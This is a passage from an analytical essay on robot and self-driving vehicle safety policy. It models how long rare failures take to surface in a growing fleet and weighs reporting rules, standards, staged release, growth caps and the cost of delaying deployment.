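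Waymo told the commission that the power cut raised no safety issues that new rules should address. That is reasonable for dark traffic lights, since its cars crossed thousands of them, but less convincing for remote support. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car, so outsiders can't judge whether a fleet five times as large would have enough remote support.

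From July 2027, a Chinese national standard will require makers of self-driving vehicles to test them in simulation, on closed courses and on roads, and will set rules for how a vehicle should bring itself to safety, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). The ifeng commentary says the draft submitted for approval in June also required vehicles to cope on their own when communications fail. The standard doesn't apply to household robots.

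Shared software makes testing more useful, because a fault in one robot's policy is present in every copy. In Fei and colleagues' simulated tests, moving the camera was enough to make a good policy fail most of the time. A maker that planned to mount the camera lower on next year's model could discover this problem before building any, although it would have to test each kind of change separately.

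Success rates only partly measure safety unless the test also checks for hazards such as a lit burner. Tests that change one condition at a time also miss failures that require several conditions together, as Waymo's collision with a utility pole did. With 20 conditions to vary, there are 190 possible pairs and 4,845 possible sets of four. A simulator can test many of these combinations, but only with hazards that somebody thought to include.

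Limits on the robot's design are more dependable against hazards that nobody thought of. A heat sensor that shuts off the stove works no matter why the robot left it on, as long as the sensor doesn't rely on the same software or network as the robot.

A maker could also run two different policies, each on half of its robots. Suppose each policy had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance per year of failing on every robot that runs it. The average harm would be the same as with one policy, but the chance of the whole fleet failing in the same year would drop from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million. The real benefit would be smaller, because both policies would probably share training data and a cloud service. Each policy would also gain experience half as fast, so ordinary faults would take longer to find.

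## How much time is left to intervene, and what can be done in it?

For very rare failures, there may be no time left to intervene once public records show a pattern, and better reporting would gain more time than slower growth. Suppose that general-purpose robots seriously injure someone once in 100 million hours and that 5% of these injuries are reported. In the central scenario, the third report would come after about nine years, when 6.4 million robots are in use. A company that logs every failure would record its third case in less than four years, when about 370,000 robots are in use.

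### Combining growth and detection

If N₀ robots are in use now and the number grows at rate g, there will be N₀ × e^(gt) after t years. If each works h hours a year, their total exposure by then is:

**E(t) = h × N₀ × (e^(gt) − 1) / g**

Multiplying this by the failure rate λ and the reported share r gives the expected number of reports. Setting that number to k and solving for t gives the waiting time:

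**t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk / (λrhN₀))**

The number of robots in use at that time is:

**N(t) = N₀ + gk / (λrh)**

The next table uses 50,000 robots, 500 hours a year each, three reports and one failure per 100 million hours. That failure rate is about one-thirtieth of the hourly death rate on American roads, if cars average 30 miles an hour.

| Growth | Reported share | Years until three expected reports | Robots in use by then | Failures by then |
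|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling yearly | 1 in 10 | 6.4 | 4.2 million | 30 |
| Doubling yearly | all | 3.2 | 470,000 | 3 |
| Quadrupling yearly | 1 in 10 | 3.7 | 8.4 million | 30 |
| Quadrupling yearly | all | 2.1 | 880,000 | 3 |

If one failure in ten is reported, it takes 3 billion robot-hours to produce three reports, however fast the fleet grows. A fleet that quadruples every year reaches that total sooner than a slower-growing one, but it has more robots by then because most of them are new and have worked few hours each.

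The number of failures by the third report is the same at both growth rates, because it depends only on how many reports someone needs to notice the problem and what share of failures is reported. Faster growth therefore doesn't mean that more people are injured before the third report, but it leaves more robots to fix afterwards.

### The three scenarios

The next table applies the formula to the slow, central and fast scenarios, which differ in how soon robots become useful in factories, shops and homes. It compares outsiders, who see 5% of injuries, with a company that logs all of them.

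| Scenario | Years until a million robots | Years until outsiders have three reports | Robots in use by then | Years until the company has three cases | Robots in use by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (40% a year) | 8.9 | 13.1 | 4.1 million | 4.8 | 250,000 |
| Central (70% a year) | 5.6 | 9.1 | 6.4 million | 3.8 | 370,000 |
| Fast (100% a year) | 4.3 | 7.4 | 8.4 million | 3.2 | 470,000 |

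The time to intervene runs out when there are too many robots to change cheaply. For a fault that needs a new part, a million robots is a reasonable cut-off, though any cut-off is a judgement. If each repair cost $300, repairing them all would cost $300 million.

By that definition, outsiders have no window in any scenario, because their third report comes three to four years too late. The company has about four years in the slow scenario, two in the central one and one in the fast one. With a cut-off of 10 million robots, outsiders would have 2.7 years in the slow scenario, ten months in the central one and three months in the fast one.

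More frequent failures are easier to catch in time. At one injury per 10 million hours, outsiders in the central scenario would have their third report after 4.9 years, about eight months before the millionth robot.

### Which input matters most

Each row below changes only one input from its value for outsiders in the central scenario. The unchanged values give 9.1 years and 6.4 million robots.

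| Input | Range | Years until three reports | Robots in use by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | one per billion hours to one per 10 million | 13.5 to 4.9 | 64 million to 690,000 |
| Reported share | 1% to 15% | 12.2 to 7.1 | 32 million to 2.2 million |
| Hours per robot | 80 to 1,000 a year | 12.6 to 7.9 | 40 million to 3.2 million |
| Reports needed | 10 to 1 | 11.4 to 7.1 | 21 million to 2.2 million |
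| Growth | 40% to 100% a year | 13.1 to 7.4 | 4.1 million to 8.4 million |
| Robots in use now | 25,000 to 100,000 | 10.4 to 7.9 | 6.4 million to 6.5 million |

The failure rate has the largest effect, but nobody knows it in advance. Of the inputs governments could change, the share of failures that get reported matters most. A perfect count of today's robots would hardly improve the forecast of how many there will be when the third report arrives.

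The hours per robot are also very uncertain. On the central estimate, today's robots work a total of about 4 million autonomous hours a year, or roughly 80 each, so they would soon have to become much busier to reach the assumed 500. If they don't, the failure will stay hidden for longer but will also injure fewer people each year.

### Where the formula goes wrong

Chance alone could add more than a year to the wait for three reports. When the expected number of reports reaches three, there is still a 42% chance that fewer than three have arrived. In the central scenario, the chance of at least three reports reaches 95% after 10.5 years, when 13 million robots are in use.

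The failure rate may also fall as robots learn. If the fleet doubled every year while the failure rate halved, the fleet would still have one failure every four years. If a tenth of failures were reported, three reports would take 120 years to accumulate. That would be a good outcome because injuries, though mostly unreported, would stay rare. A rising failure rate would be worse, and could happen if robots moved from modern kitchens into older ones.

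The formula treats all robots as one fleet, but different makers' robots may fail in different ways. If ten makers each had a tenth of the robots and only one maker's policy had the fault, outsiders in the central scenario would wait 13.5 years for three reports instead of 9.1. By then, the faulty fleet would be about as large as in the single-fleet case, at 6.4 million robots, but there would be 64 million robots in total.

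A third report also doesn't guarantee that anyone sees the pattern, especially if the reports are vague. A single report may be enough if it includes a complete log, as it was for Waymo's collision with a utility pole. The formula can't give a warning time for faults that disable the whole fleet at once, because those may produce no earlier reports.

### How long it takes to act

The robot fleet keeps growing while people investigate a failure and decide what to do. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within 120 days. If a more detailed engineering analysis follows, it aims to finish that within a year. The agency has usually taken much longer, according to *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general.

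In the audit's sample from 2018 and 2019, preliminary evaluations had been open for 617 days on average and engineering analyses for 1,001. The averages for 2021 were 296 and 307 days, although the second figure comes from a single case. Many investigations in both samples were still open when the auditors counted the days, so the true durations were longer.

According to Insurance Journal (2023), NHTSA's deputy head replied that the agency doesn't wait for an investigation to close before holding a manufacturer accountable. The audit partly supports this. In 2019 NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls but opened only 88 investigations, often because companies decided on a recall first. Five of Waymo's six recalls came within about ten weeks of the first known event. Slow investigations matter most when a company disputes the problem or isn't looking for it.

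The table shows how many times larger the fleet becomes during delays of different lengths. Waymo's delays run from the first known event until the last of its cars received the fix. NHTSA's longest figure is the sum of the 2018–2019 averages for both stages.

| Action | Time taken | Slow | Central | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick software fix (Waymo, utility pole) | 16 days | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
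| Preliminary evaluation (NHTSA, 2021) | 296 days | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Slow software fix (Waymo, gates and chains) | 753 days | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Full defect investigation (NHTSA, 2018–2019) | 1,618 days | 4.4 | 10 | 22 |
| New law (EU Machinery Regulation, proposal to application) | 5.75 years | 6.9 | 21 | 54 |

In the central scenario, a company with complete logs has about 1.9 years between its third case and the millionth robot. A quick software fix would use hardly any of that time, and a preliminary evaluation as long as those of 2021 would leave about a year. A fix as slow as the one for gates and chains would come too late. If a law took as long as the Machinery Regulation, work on it would have to start now for it to apply by the time there are a million robots.

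The delay also adds injuries. About 60 have occurred by the time outsiders have their third report. In the central scenario, one or two more would occur if the fix took 16 days, and about 570 more if the response took 1,618 days. A 1,618-day response would add about 210 injuries in the slow scenario and 1,240 in the fast one.

A recall takes longer when software can't fix the fault. Mechanics had to remove faulty Takata airbag inflators from each car by hand, for example. The inflators had killed 24 people in the United States by January 2023, according to the audit. Removing a part from a household robot could be even harder, because the maker may not know where the robot is after its first owner sells it.

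### Safety standards under development

Standards could save time because they can require safeguards before anyone has been hurt, but those for humanoids are only now being written. The most important drafts are ISO 13482, which covers service robots, including those in homes, and ISO 25785-1, which will cover industrial robots that have to keep their balance.

The revision of ISO 13482 has already taken almost five years. It began in November 2021 and had a public draft in August 2024, according to *Robotics*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that the text was in final approval but still unpublished in September 2026. In the central scenario, a fleet grows about thirteenfold in the same length of time.

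The new edition may not settle much for home robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Home robot safety is all about relationships* (2026) reports that the proposed update covers how to identify hazards and assess risks, but doesn't set limits or propose test methods. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, considers this a problem because people and robots interact in complicated ways in a home. General wording has the advantage that it can apply to robots nobody has designed yet, but a maker could follow it carefully without testing whether the robot detects a burner under a dishcloth.

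ISO 25785-1 is at an earlier stage. According to the proposal for the standard, such robots were already at work even though no safety standard covered them. Novanta, which takes part in the drafting, writes in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025, and describes a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028. The committee draft excludes homes, as well as robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls.

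European makers will have to comply with the Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027, before either standard is likely to be much help. According to a guide cited by Le Fil Robotique, none of five ISO texts relevant to humanoids had been published. The same robot may fall under different standards in a factory and in a shop, so a buyer has to decide how it will be used before checking whether it complies.

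China has moved faster, publishing six national standards for humanoids that take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily (2026). They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half a walking pace, and a success rate of at least 90% at grasping rigid objects with one arm. The speed limit should make collisions less harmful. The success rate is a poor measure of safety, because a robot that meets it could still drop one glass in ten and injure someone.

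The Robot Report expected that the remaining two to three years of standards work would reduce the pressure to rush humanoids to market. But the total number shipped tripled in the first nine months of 2026, so there is little sign of restraint. Le Fil Robotique reports that the head of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics has asked American policymakers to prefer voluntary, industry-led standards to binding rules, and points out that the company has a commercial interest in the outcome.

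Research may not fill the gaps quickly either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, and fewer with cybersecurity or standards.

### Reporting failures and hours of use

A reporting rule for home robots could follow NHTSA's order for robotaxis and require makers to report every serious injury. It would add a requirement to report how many hours their robots had worked on their own and how many under remote control. Regulators would need those hours to tell whether a robot had many reported injuries because it was dangerous or because it was widely used.

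If such a rule raised the reported share of injuries from 5% to 50%, outsiders in the central scenario would have three reports after 4.9 years rather than 9.1. At the third report, about 690,000 robots would be in use rather than 6.4 million, and six people would have been injured rather than 60. If growth were slowed to 40% a year instead, 4.1 million robots would be in use at the third report, and 60 people would still have been injured.

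A legal duty to report may not raise the share that far on its own. For surgical robots, about 15% of malfunctions seem to reach the American database despite mandatory reporting. At 15%, the third report on home robots would come after 7.1 years, with 2.2 million in use. The share could be higher if robots sent reports automatically whenever a person was hurt nearby, or if inspectors checked a sample of logs against the maker's reports.

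A new reporting rule for robots would achieve little if nobody had time to read and compare the reports. In 2019 NHTSA received 75,267 complaints, of which 32,482 needed a closer look. Staff in its defect investigation divisions grew from 54 in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but the number of new investigations hardly changed.

Reports would be more useful if each identified the exact robot. A Chinese draft plan for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028 includes unique identifiers for robots, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). If a hospital or fire brigade recorded the identifier, investigators could look up the model and the software it was running.

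Governments wouldn't lose much evidence by starting such a rule a few years from now, if they started before the fleet was large. When a fleet grows by 70% a year, about 41% of all the hours it has ever worked fall in the latest year, and 65% in the latest two.

### Near-misses

Near-miss data could give a much earlier warning. If robots have 100 near-misses for every injury, recording 1% of the near-misses would produce three reports as quickly as recording every injury. In the central scenario, those three reports would take 3.8 years. If 5% of near-misses were recorded, they would take about a year and a half, when only 114,000 robots would be in use.

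Nobody knows the real ratio, and companies might define near-misses narrowly to keep their numbers low. A regulator could partly prevent this by listing a few events that sensors can detect, such as a burner still lit ten minutes after the robot has left the kitchen, or a robot touching a person with more than a set force. Companies that log carelessly would also look safer unless they had to show that their sensors could detect these events.

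### Staged release

Under staged release, a maker could sell more robots only after those already in use had met a safety threshold. The rule of three is a simple way to set the size of each stage. If a stage ends without a serious injury, the true injury rate is probably below three per stage. If the next stage had ten times as many robot-hours, it could average up to 30 serious injuries, while one with twice as many could average up to six.

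| Robots, each working 500 hours in a year | Injury rate ruled out if nobody is hurt |
|---|---|
| 300 | more than one per 50,000 hours |
| 3,000 | more than one per 500,000 hours |
| 30,000 | more than one per 5 million hours |
| 300,000 | more than one per 50 million hours |

Even the last stage would have about a 22% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 100 million hours. Staged release can limit how many people a hidden fault hurts at each step, but it can't prove that no fault remains. Smaller steps are safer but slower. If each stage lasts a year, a fleet that grows tenfold per stage goes from 300 robots to 300,000 in three years, while one that doubles takes ten.

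Each software update may invalidate earlier experience, as Koopman argues. A regulator could require makers to leave the main control policy unchanged during a stage, except for urgent fixes. The robots would improve more slowly, but their operating hours would be evidence about the software that the next buyers get. A threshold should also require a variety of homes, since 3,000 new flats could all lack the type of stove that the robot handles badly.

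In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman points out that regulators don't tend to recall a car merely because it crashes more than others, if nobody can identify a specific defect. Thresholds can cover such cases, because a maker whose robots hurt more people than the threshold allowed would have to stop expanding even if it couldn't explain the injuries.

### Caps on growth

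A cap on the number of robots delays the third report but does not reduce the number of people injured before it, which is still about 60 if outsiders see 5% of injuries. After that report, a cap means there are fewer robots to repair and fewer people are hurt while regulators respond. A cap is therefore most useful if the response will be slow, or if the danger is a shared fault that could stop every robot on the same day.

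The United States already has a partial cap, though for a different reason. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission put foreign-made advanced robots on its list of unacceptable security risks, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026). New devices on the list can't get the authorisation they generally need for import or sale. Chinese makers supply about 95% of humanoids, so this could considerably slow the spread of robots in America, at least until domestic makers expand.

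The listing shows that a government can restrict sales quickly when it already has the legal power. But the listing is based on where robots are made, so an American-made robot that leaves burners on could still spread freely.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easy to control before anyone knows its harms and hard to control afterwards. At $300 per robot, refitting today's 50,000 robots would cost about $15 million, while refitting the 6.4 million in use at the time of the third public report would cost about $1.9 billion. But a regulator who demanded the repair today would have no failure to cite as evidence, and there is only about a 28% chance that the failure will happen even once in the next year.

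Collingridge's answer was to keep technology easy to change, because people will often be wrong about what it will do. For a household robot, this could mean a spare connection for another sensor, parts that owners can replace themselves, and a way to switch off cooking without switching off everything else. These measures add to the cost of every robot, and most may never be needed, but they still cost less than trying to guess which failure will come first.

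Acting later is also harder when households rely more on their robots. A family that still knows how to cook can manage without its robot for a month while engineers fix the stove fault. Someone who has replaced a paid carer with a robot may not be able to.

### When delay costs lives

Delaying a machine also causes harm if it is safer than the people it would replace. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), another RAND study, compared allowing sales of self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions tested, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

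RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two timelines for introducing self-driving cars. If cars 10% safer had gone on sale in 2020 and improved to 90% safer by 2035, they would have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators had waited until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, the total would have been 580,000. The gap comes mostly from the 20-year delay. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband led a self-driving vehicle company at the time, and says this did not influence the study.

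The result depends on how self-driving cars improve. Kalra and Groves found that waiting could do about as well only if the cars became much safer without widespread use, which they thought implausible. Waymo's record makes it look more plausible. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 271 million miles. That distance is less than a hundredth of one percent of what Americans drive in a year. But this improvement took many years, and human drivers killed tens of thousands of people in each of them. Now that the cars are this much safer, further delay probably does more harm than it did in 2017.

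Deploying the technology too early also risks delaying it. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* reports Groves's warning that if early deaths shocked an unprepared public, the technology might be put "on ice for 20 years". That is as long as the wait in RAND's cautious scenario, and far longer than the three-month pause in Chinese permits after the Wuhan stoppage. Kalra thought the right threshold for deployment was probably somewhere between cars that are just better than average and cars that are nearly perfect.

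Koopman points out that a good average can hide who gets hurt. He imagines a country where self-driving cars cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child hit by a speeding car on a school crossing. Few people would accept that, even though it would save 30,000 lives a year. The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows why a company should have to fix a fault that endangers children even when its average safety record is excellent. It doesn't show that 40,000 deaths would be better.

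Both sides also compare driverless cars to medicine. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon who argues that doctors end a trial early when a treatment works too well to withhold, and that driverless cars have reached that point. It also quotes a critic who says a drug trial with as many deaths would have been halted. The critic's comparison is weak because patients die in many good trials, and deaths count against a drug only if more patients die with it than without it. The surgeon's comparison is better, but a trial has a control group and stopping rules that researchers set in advance. Releasing robots in stages would provide something similar.

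The argument for speed is much weaker for home robots so far. RAND assumed that self-driving cars would already be safer than people when they went on sale, and nobody has shown this for home robots. By waiting, households would mostly lose free time, which matters, but less than lives do.

Withdrawing robots to fix a fault could cause more injuries than it avoids if the robots also prevent injuries. For example, if they prevented one serious injury per million hours of work and the fault caused one per 100 million, withdrawing them for a month would lead to about a hundred serious injuries for every one it avoided. If the robots prevented none, people would only have to do their own chores for a month.

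People who forget to turn off the stove might gain the most from a robot that cooks, but they are also among the least likely to notice if the robot leaves it on. A maker could test whether its robots make homes safer by offering the first ones to a random half of the households that apply, then comparing their burns, falls and fires with those of the households still waiting. Serious injuries might be too rare for a small trial to measure a difference, but minor ones would start to show whether waiting is safer.
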